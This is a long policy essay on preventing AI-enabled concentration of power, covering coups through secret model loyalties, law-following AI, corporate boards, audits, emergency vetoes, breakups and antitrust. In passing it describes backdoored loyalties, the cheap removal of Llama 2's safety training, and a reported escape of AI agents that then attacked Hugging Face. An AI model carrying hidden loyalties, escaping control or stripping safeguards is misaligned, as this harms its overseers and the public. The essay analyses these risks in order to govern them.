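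*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that a small group could seize power once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of government could replace them with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would spread as the army and the civil service adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems for long enough to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might oppose them.

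They propose safeguards against each route. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and would train models to follow those rules. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop both insiders and outsiders from tampering with models. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems, so that the executive would not have far better AI than the legislature or courts.

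The argument cannot be tested directly against past coups, because it concerns systems that could replace most of a government's staff. Its safeguards can also conflict, since giving more bodies access to a powerful model makes it harder for one leader to monopolise but gives thieves more places to steal it from.

Anthropic has adopted one of these safeguards. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. That could stop a customer or a single employee from using Claude this way. It offers less protection against whoever controls training, who could train a new version without the rule.

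### AI systems that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. If a minister ordered such an agent to destroy evidence, it would refuse, as a conscientious civil servant should. The agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers this the proposal's central innovation.

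When a leader replaces government staff with AI agents, he loses employees who might have refused illegal orders. Agents designed to obey the law would restore some of those refusals. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments entrust agents with public power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. Verification is difficult because a model that obeys the law during a test may still break it later.

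One objection to law-following AI is that whoever makes the law then commands the AI. Suppose a head of government controls the legislature and passes an act that lets him stop payments to his critics. A law-following payroll system would stop the payments, whereas human clerks might have stalled, leaked the plan or resigned.

The objection is weaker where a constitution limits what a legislature can enact and independent courts enforce it. A leader who has to change the law first must usually act in public, which gives opponents time to organise and sue. But this protection depends on whose reading of the law the AI system follows. If it accepts the opinion of the leader's own lawyers, he can break the law without having to change it first. The system's instructions would have to specify which courts' rulings are binding and what it should do while a case is pending.

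The law may also permit things that people have good reason to fear. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. A model that merely followed the law would have met this demand, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order in March.

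### Company boards and trusts

Despite its minority stake, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can dismiss them at any time. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. These are strong formal rights, but when the arrangement began, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, the company's chief executive, also sat on the company's board. This overlap left little separation between the body with oversight powers and the one it was meant to oversee.

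Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, trustees with no financial stake choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees cannot halt a model themselves and must rely on the directors they choose. The original terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

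Both arrangements depend on directors being able to dismiss a chief executive, which OpenAI's non-profit board tried to do in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", but gave few details. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

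The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff and its main investor. Many employees also had shares they hoped to sell, which gave them a financial motive to resist the board. Their refusal to cooperate was the kind of check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing, but here it protected an executive from the people meant to oversee him.

This does not mean such boards are useless. A board that had published its evidence and had a successor ready might have won over the staff. The employees also knew whom they were supporting and could leave if he later abused his position. If AI comes to do most of their work, they will have less power either to protect a chief executive or to stop him.

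### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord divides the audit function on paper, but no court can enforce it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), republished from Axios, found no new laws and no real enforcement by the end of November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing away from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

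### Audits, embedded evaluators and the power to block training

Amodei had called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a detailed list:

- Developers would assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
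- Government bodies, or third parties they license, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
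- The authorities could block a model that reached a set capability without matching safety and security.

These rules would divide the authority to train, deploy, audit and halt AI models between companies and the state. They are less specific about who sets a model's instructions. Evaluators might discover that an executive had changed those instructions, but the company would still write them.

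Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But evaluators need more than this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says that the companies have since let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also asks who will audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough.

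Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on Politico's reporting. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions would not cover a president who used an obedient model to identify and punish his critics.

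Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask to halt a model, and only federal judges in Washington, D.C., could grant the request. Judges could therefore stop the department from blocking a model for political reasons. But if the department chose to do nothing, no other agency could bring the case.

Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. If he is right, the rules would leave customers with fewer suppliers. Anthropic's June framework would limit this effect by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold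 War playbook*.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far the most capable AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text.

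A capability limit would reduce the power available to any executive or president, however they divided it, but someone has to verify that companies comply. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on agreement among developers, with no named verifier and no stated consequence for a company that breaks the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist has also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. There is also a dispute over whether rivals would need an antitrust exemption to make such an agreement.

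Some legislators would rather ban such systems than divide control of them. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Four societal actors in "The Digital Gorilla"

Company boards and federal audits each add one or two checks. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader design. It treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and maps how each actor uses five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. The map is meant to show where AI has upset the existing balance, so that institutions at several levels can restore it.

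Applying the map to the director of the only payroll system would show that her company and its AI hold economic power over every household. It would also show that she has gained authoritative power, because the system determines who receives a public benefit. A regulator that looked only at the payroll software's safety could miss both kinds of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues similarly criticize existing rules for concentrating on how people use AI and paying less attention to who controls its development.

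Madison's scheme needs branches with wills of their own, but the fourth actor, the AI system, does not help the director's opponents if it obeys her. If it could overrule her on its own judgment, residents would have a check that nobody elected and that might be hard to remove. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI systems actors only because of what they do in society, without claiming that they are persons. On that reading, the people, the state and rival enterprises still have to provide the checks. The design also assumes a liberal democracy, as they acknowledge, so it offers little to residents whose courts and elections have already failed.

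### A rogue executive, a head of government, and both together

Three scenarios show where each arrangement would fail. In the first, a chief executive secretly has a model trained to favour him. In the second, a head of government orders a developer to help him monitor and punish critics. In the third, the two cooperate. The executive supplies the model, and the head of government tells officials not to interfere with it.

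| Arrangement | Rogue executive | Head of government | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Can dismiss the directors or stop a release, if it finds out | Directors can refuse, but he can put pressure on them | Little protection unless directors defy both |
| Anthropic's trust | Its directors can vote to dismiss him, if they find out | Directors can refuse, but he can put pressure on them | Little protection unless directors defy both |
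| White House accord | An auditor might notice, but cannot compel him to stop | No protection, since he chooses the overseer | No protection |
| Amodei's principles | Evaluators might notice, and the authorities could block the model | He could misuse the power to block | State laws and private lawsuits might still work |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Limit the capability he can misuse, if someone verifies them | Same limit, same gap | The executive could misreport and officials could accept it |
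| Law-following AI | Refuses illegal orders unless he retrains it | Refuses illegal orders until he changes the law | One can change the law and the other the model |
| Four-actor design | The state and rival companies can resist | Courts, the people and enterprises can resist | Depends on courts and voters outside their control |

The power to block training is the hardest to judge. It could stop a rogue executive before he had a finished model. But a president who controlled the regulator could also use it to threaten developers, since one that refused to help him might never get its next model through an audit. Requiring a court's approval, as Anthropic's draft bill does, reduces that risk.

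When the executive and the president cooperate, the danger is that officials will fail to act. Lau and colleagues describe Nvidia's case as a possible warning. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating one of the company's major customers for suspected chip smuggling. According to the New York Times, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure, and the transfer does not prove improper influence. But if the law lets only one department bring a case, a company needs to persuade only that department not to.

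Legislators could close this gap by letting several bodies, such as state attorneys general and an inspector appointed by Congress, ask a court to halt a model. Evaluators would report to all of them so that no single recipient could suppress a finding. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules than the federal government's. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. A governor from the opposing party would then have the means and a political motive to act when the federal government would not.

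### Vetoes in an emergency

Every additional veto can delay an urgent decision. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An attack by an AI system, or by people using one, could be over before a committee met.

The delay depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose five people hold keys to a model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable at a given moment. If all five must agree, they can act immediately only 59 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, they can do so 99 per cent of the time. The lower threshold is less safe. If each holder also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent, while the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. Requiring three holders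 is still much safer than relying on a single holder, where the risk is 10 per cent, but that advantage disappears if one person appoints three of the five.

Stopping a new model can require fewer people than starting one. For example, one key-holder could pause the model for 48 hours, but three would have to agree to extend the pause. A mistaken pause would then delay the model by two days.

Longer waits slow development more. If a developer takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the last, it can produce about three generations a year. Adding a 60-day wait before each cycle reduces that to two, if no useful work continues during the wait. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which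 it may still use models it has judged safe for internal use in security and safety research.

Some emergencies require people to start a system quickly, for example to defend a power grid against a cyberattack. A leader could be allowed to act alone for a short time, but might then claim the emergency had never ended. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to end military action that Congress has not authorised. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air strikes in Libya beyond that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

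A leader's emergency authority over an AI system can have a firmer deadline. His key could stop working after 72 hours unless two other keyholders renewed it. The expiry would have to be enforced on hardware that neither he nor his appointees administered.

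## What deconcentration costs when the inequality is benign

A veto that delays an urgent decision may be worth having if it restrains someone who could otherwise act alone. It is harder to justify in the first country of the worked example, where the owners are much richer than the wage households, but working courts and competition among a dozen AI companies limit the owners' power. A control remedy there would remove little domination and could leave everyone with weaker AI or more danger.

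### A training budget split in two

Suppose the country's legislature divides its largest AI company into two, each with half the computing budget. A language model's error falls in a fairly regular way as its developer spends more computing power on training:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the next word of a text, *C* is the computing power, and *E* is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. Researchers estimate *A* and *α* from experiments. The 2022 results of Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind imply an *α* of about 0.15, if the developer optimally balances model size and the amount of text. Halving *C* then multiplies the removable error by 2^0.15, or about 1.11.

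The table extends this to more firms. Its last column assumes that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, an estimate cited by Goldstein and Salib.

| Firms sharing the budget | Extra removable error | Time to match the undivided firm's model on the smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 months |
| 2 | 11% | 8 months |
| 4 | 23% | 16 months |
| 8 | 37% | 24 months |

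An eight-month delay matters little to someone who uses AI to plan meals, but more to a patient whose treatment the stronger model would have helped find.

The calculation assumes that total spending stays the same, the successors are as skilled as the original company, and they share no results. It also assumes that the relation holds for models much larger than those Hoffmann's team tested. The relation describes training on text, whereas developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning.

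The link between error and usefulness is also uncertain. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the undivided firm's model has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each. If the failure rate rises by 11 per cent along with the error, to 1.11 per cent, the chance of finishing the task without a failure drops from about 37 to 33 per cent, a change most users would barely notice.

These diminishing returns help followers stay close to the leader, and they also mean that the loss of scale from a breakup does modest harm. Duplicated research, which the formula leaves out, may cause a larger loss.

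Total spending might also fall. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that could supply all the world's ping-pong balls. If someone builds a second one, competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner recovers the cost of their factory. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the view that some monopoly profit, like the profit a patent protects, can be necessary to reward innovation. If a breakup removed that profit, investors might not fund the next model.

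### Who keeps the value of an innovation

When a better model arrives late, its developer loses profit, but its users may lose much more. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and concluded that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

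If the same ratio held for AI, a control remedy that prevented an innovation worth $100 billion would cost its makers $2.2 billion and everyone else, including the wage households, $97.8 billion. Barnett (2026) similarly complains that campaigns to break up the large technology platforms are hard to reconcile with the value that people in all income groups have gained from digital technology.

Nordhaus's figure is an average for an economy in which most innovators had competitors. A company without competitors could keep more of the value of its innovations, so the figure fits the benign case better than the case of domination. The figure also covers only the extra profit from innovating. If Growiec and colleagues are right that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of computers and robots, consumers could keep most of the value of each new model and still fall behind those owners.

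AI is too new for anyone to repeat the calculation, which needs decades of data. The closest substitute is a 2025 estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson of how much Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for some 82 million users. They estimated that four leading suppliers earned about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI in 2024.

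On these figures, the suppliers took in about 7 per cent of the combined $104 billion, and that share was revenue rather than profit. But investors were covering some of the suppliers' losses, so part of what users gained was a subsidy that may not last. The estimate also leaves out any wages that workers lost to AI.

A breakup can benefit consumers if it ends monopoly pricing. In the country with a dozen suppliers, competition already keeps prices close to cost, so customers would get almost nothing from a breakup to make up for a weaker model.

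### More competitors in a race

Bova and colleagues studied the windfall clause by extending the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The original model implies that a breakup can increase the chance of disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by the firms' enmity, *e*.

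This is because the leader must leave the runner-up nothing to gain by taking more risk. Suppose the lead is 0.2, *e* is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up can win only by going below 0.2, which gives it at most a 20 per cent chance of enjoying the prize. Losing is worth just as much to it, since it then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving to an outcome it values at half the prize. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would undercut it and win.

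With more competitors, the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *e* is 0.5 and each firm's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is 1, even the weakest firm can catch up with a fully safe leader by abandoning safety, whereas capability matters more when the maximum is 4.

| Competitors | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 4 |
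|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 12% |
| 4 | 61% | 22% |
| 8 | 78% | 38% |

Splitting the leader into two equal companies is worse than adding a random competitor, because neither new company has a lead over the other. In the model, both then take no safety precautions, and disaster is certain.

Nobody should expect that result from a real breakup, because in the model safety work always slows a firm down, and no customers, courts or regulators punish a reckless one. Some of the model's other results are surprising, such as the finding that risk rises as firms learn more about one another's capabilities.

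If the inequality is benign, *e* should also be low, since losing to a company that cannot dominate anyone is not so bad. With *e* at 0.1 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent for two competitors and 32 per cent for eight. Extra competitors still add risk, but firms have less reason to gamble than they would if the winner could rule the others.

### Models that nobody can recall

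Open-weight models give criminals the same protection as other users. The developer of a hosted model can close an account or change the model after discovering misuse, but criminals who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it and remove its restrictions. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with little effect on its general abilities.

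Suppose fraudsters use a model to steal $10 million a month. If the company hosting it notices after three months and blocks them, the victims lose $30 million. If the model is public, the thefts continue until banks improve their defences. If that takes two years, the victims lose $240 million.

A developer that withholds a model today can still publish it next year, which it could not then undo. Customers who already have several suppliers need protection from a cut-off less urgently, so waiting harms them less.

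The harm counts against publication only if the criminals could not have used some other model. When open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, a single developer may give the banks very little extra time by withholding its model. Publication also helps the defenders, who can study the model and run it themselves.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Breaking up AI companies increases the number that would have to agree before the industry could slow down together. Going from two companies to eight raises the number of pairs that have to watch each other from one to 28, and any one company can break the agreement. Antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from coordinating, may also forbid the agreement.

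This became a practical question in 2026. In July, about 1,200 AI agents, most running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. In September, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his reasons were the July attack and the use of AI to build its successors faster than safety research could keep up.

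The race model shows why competitors might want such an agreement. If two firms are 0.05 apart and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. The race is then worth 0.1 to the leader and 0.05 to the runner-up. If both committed to full safety, it would be worth 1 and 0.5. But the runner-up could then win by cheating and lowering its safety level to just under 0.95. Anthropic's position reflects this problem. The company said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify, Lawfare reported.

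Holland & Knight warn that such an agreement could breach the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court might see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. An earlier Lawfare article argues that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear an investigation.

Developers have asked for different amounts of protection from antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic request for guidance on what current law allows. In September 2026, Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated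 slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can be structured without one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that the talks his company has been holding with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

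Federal policy supports them on information sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks and defences, as opposed to prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful precedent for reporting dangerous model behaviour, but says it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed protection for sharing information about specific threats, including loss of control over AI systems. Their proposal, as Asianet Newsable describes it, would not cover a joint slowdown.

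One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises a legal weakness in an agreement about pace. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers defending an agreement about pace would be making much the same claim.

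Most of the Chamber's experts oppose an exemption but would welcome official guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over the company's plans. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). The department's review letters also don't stop private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports one that already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI down.

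Hanley and Rao therefore have a strong case on talks. Developers have a stronger case for legal protection if they plan to make binding promises to one another about pace, but even then an exemption is only one solution. If a law made every developer wait, as Amodei's later principles would, they would not need to agree among themselves to do so.

David Sacks thinks the developers can slow down without a law or a waiver. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", arguing that their companies form a duopoly at the frontier, so nobody else is close enough to overtake them. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he would conclude that they had been seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors.

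Companies can do some of this alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. But if the two are nearly level, whichever slows down for long will fall behind the other. Sacks also writes that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". That would be an agreement between competitors, which the developers say they cannot safely make.

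His suspicion still has some basis. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described regulation combined with an exemption as "moat-digging". Companies legally allowed to meet to decide when to release models would also find it easier to agree on which customers to refuse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. An exemption granted because the inequality looked benign could make that inequality less benign.

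### When competition improves safety and innovation

Sacks also argues that competition already rewards safety. Customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, and a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability claims. The race model leaves out both pressures. If customers will pay more for a reliable model, safety work can help a firm compete.

These pressures work best when the person harmed is a customer. In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which could sue. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argues in *Slippery slop* that existing laws on negligence and dangerous products already cover AI developers. But a company worth $852 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs several trillion, so its shareholders would bear only part of the loss and have too little reason to prevent it.

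Competition can also increase innovation, as it seems to have done after AT&T's breakup. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI industry's concentration may already be holding innovation back. Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors found in 2005 that British industries with moderate competition obtained more patents than those with very little or a great deal. If AI follows the same pattern, splitting one of a dozen model developers could reduce innovation, while giving a dominant chip designer a competitor could increase it.

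Who calls the inequality benign also matters. Haidee Schwartz, an antitrust lawyer at OpenAI, described AI as "a highly competitive marketplace" in Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*, while Sacks sees a duopoly. She may have been counting every company that offers a model while he counted only the two most advanced, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in the wider count. Khan gives a reason to be cautious about such assurances. Meta began setting up its own bodies to oversee its conduct in about 2018, and she writes that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers.

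### Signs that a gap is benign

An outsider can check the claim by looking at what happened when people opposed the company or tried to leave it.

| Where to look | Sign of a benign gap | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Customers the company refused | They found an equivalent within days | Every other supplier refused them too |
| Rulings against the company | It complied within months | It delayed for years or ignored them |
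| Public critics | They kept their accounts, jobs and contracts | They lost them soon after speaking |
| New competitors | They reached customers without the leader's help | They needed its chips, data or permission |
| Laws the company opposed | Some passed, and officials enforce them | None passed, or officials exempt the company |
| People its systems assess | They can appeal to someone who can change the result | Only the company can change the result |

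A company should pass all of these tests, because failing one may be enough for it to dominate people. A payroll provider that has many critics and has lost several lawsuits can still ruin a household that has no other way to get paid this month.

A supplier's treatment of small customers is better evidence of whether it punishes critics than its treatment of large ones. Cursor kept its access to OpenAI's models, but it belonged to a company with its own frontier laboratory. It would be stronger evidence if a café owner criticised her supplier and kept her account.

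A clean record may also mean little if few people have challenged the company. Suppose 30 customers criticised it in public and none lost service. If each critic had a 10 per cent chance of being punished, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that all 30 escaped punishment. Frequent punishment is therefore unlikely, but the company might still punish critics occasionally, which may be enough to frighten others. The count also leaves out people who were too afraid to speak, so a researcher would have to ask them in confidence what they had decided not to say.

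The company should not supply the only evidence. Courts also publish rulings, and a regulator can require former customers' records or test how long it takes to move an account. Someone also needs to repeat the checks whenever a company takes over an essential service. A supplier of office software could pass every test and, within two months, win the contract to run the country's payroll and gain the power to stop anyone's wages.

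## The Progressive Era's combination of remedies

Between 1887 and 1916, the United States used both kinds of remedy. It restrained railways and industrial "trusts" with control remedies, and later began to tax the fortunes their owners had made. Historians call the later part of this period the Progressive Era.

A trust was originally a legal device for separating income rights from control rights. In 1882 the owners of about forty oil companies handed their shares to the nine trustees of the Standard Oil Trust. The owners still received dividends, while the trustees ran the companies as one business. People soon used "trust" for any combination that controlled most of an industry.

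### What each law changed

| Measure | What it did | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887, and Hepburn Act, 1906 | Required "reasonable and just" railway rates, then let a federal commission set maximum rates | Control, though lower rates also left more income with farmers |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | Banned agreements in restraint of trade, and monopolisation | Control |
| Tillman Act, 1907 | Barred companies from giving money to federal election campaigns | Control, by limiting what wealth can buy |
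| Income tax, 1913 | Taxed incomes above $3,000 at 1 to 7 per cent | Sharing |
| Direct election of senators, 1913 | Let voters choose senators, instead of state legislatures | Control over the government itself |
| Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, 1914 | Restricted mergers and created a commission to police unfair competition | Control |
| Estate tax, 1916 | Taxed estates above $50,000 at 1 to 10 per cent | Sharing |

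Congress had helped create the railways' power. The historian Richard White told Thompson that the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864 left the government with the risk and guaranteed private companies the profits. The 1887 Act did little to correct this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission created by the Act could not set rates, and railways won 15 of the 16 rate cases the Court decided up to 1905. The commission gained real power over rates only with the Hepburn Act of 1906.

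The Tillman Act and the direct election of senators resemble Walzer's blocked exchanges. Standard Oil had given $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896. In 1899 agents of the copper magnate William Clark bribed Montana legislators to send him to the Senate. The Tillman Act left a large gap because company executives could still donate their own money, and no agency was responsible for enforcing the act.

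The federal income tax began small. Someone with an income of $1 million in 1914 owed about 6 per cent of it. In its first fiscal year the tax raised about $28 million from individuals, or 29 cents per resident. The government spent the money on its ordinary costs and, unlike Alaska's dividend, the tax did not guarantee anyone an income.

Historians disagree about whom the reforms served. Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large companies wanted much of the regulation, because competition was hurting them and they could not stop it themselves. Railways did support a 1903 law against secret discounts for big customers, because the discounts had been costing them money. Sacks makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan for AI.

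### The ban on cartels and the merger wave

The Sherman Act may have made industry more concentrated. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to break up a company that refined almost all the country's sugar, ruling that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. Between 1897 and 1899 it ruled against cartels, in which independent railways or pipe makers had agreed on prices. Companies that wanted to avoid competition could now expect legal trouble if they formed a cartel, but not if they merged.

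More than 1,800 firms disappeared into combinations between 1895 and 1904, according to an estimate cited in *Can Protective Tariffs Induce Industrial Consolidations?* (Ahumada-Paras, 2025). Perhaps half of American manufacturing capacity took part in mergers between 1898 and 1902, and the government challenged none of these mergers between competitors until 1904. *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984) argues that the court rulings explain the timing of the mergers.

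Bittlingmayer argues that banning cartels can lead companies to merge when they otherwise would not have. Cartels often collapse when members cheat, but merging also has costs, such as the difficulty of managing a huge company. Suppose a group of firms can earn an extra $100 million a year by acting together. A cartel that collapses half the time brings in $50 million on average. A merger secures the full $100 million but adds $60 million in costs, leaving $40 million, so the firms prefer the cartel. If a court bans it, merging becomes their best choice, because competition would leave them with no extra profit.

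Lamoreaux gives a different explanation in *The Great Merger Movement*. Manufacturers had built expensive mass-production plants during very fast growth after 1887. When a deep depression began in 1893, they fought price wars too severe for any cartel to control. They merged to stop the price wars when share prices recovered at the end of the decade. Her account does not list the Sherman Act among the causes. Her 1985 book, *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*, supports this by comparing makers of wire nails, who formed a consolidation, with makers of steel rails, who did not. The nail industry's faster growth might explain the difference, but the law cannot, because it applied to both industries.

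Tariffs are a third explanation. A tax on imports lets domestic producers charge more before foreign goods undercut them, so they have more to gain by combining. Ahumada-Paras compared industries with different levels of import competition, before and after the tariff laws of 1890, 1894 and 1897. The more exposed industries had larger surges in consolidation after their tariffs rose.

The causes of the merger wave are hard to separate, mainly because a tariff increase, the first ruling against railway price-fixing and the start of the economic recovery all came in 1897. Ahumada-Paras can separate tariffs from the rest because they affected some industries more than others. The court rulings applied much more widely, so their effect is harder to isolate. Britain had a merger wave at about the same time with neither high tariffs nor a Sherman Act. The ban on cartels therefore probably pushed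 some firms into mergers, but many would have merged without it.

Economists also dispute how much power the mergers created. Lamoreaux finds that most of the new giants soon lost market share because their high prices attracted competitors, though U.S. Steel was an exception because it controlled supplies of iron ore. *Are mega-mergers anticompetitive?* (Banerjee and Eckard, 1998) found that participants in the mergers gained 12 to 18 per cent in value while their competitors lost value. If investors had expected the merged companies simply to restrict output and raise prices, competitors should have gained value too. Investors may instead have expected the new companies to be more efficient, or to drive their rivals out.

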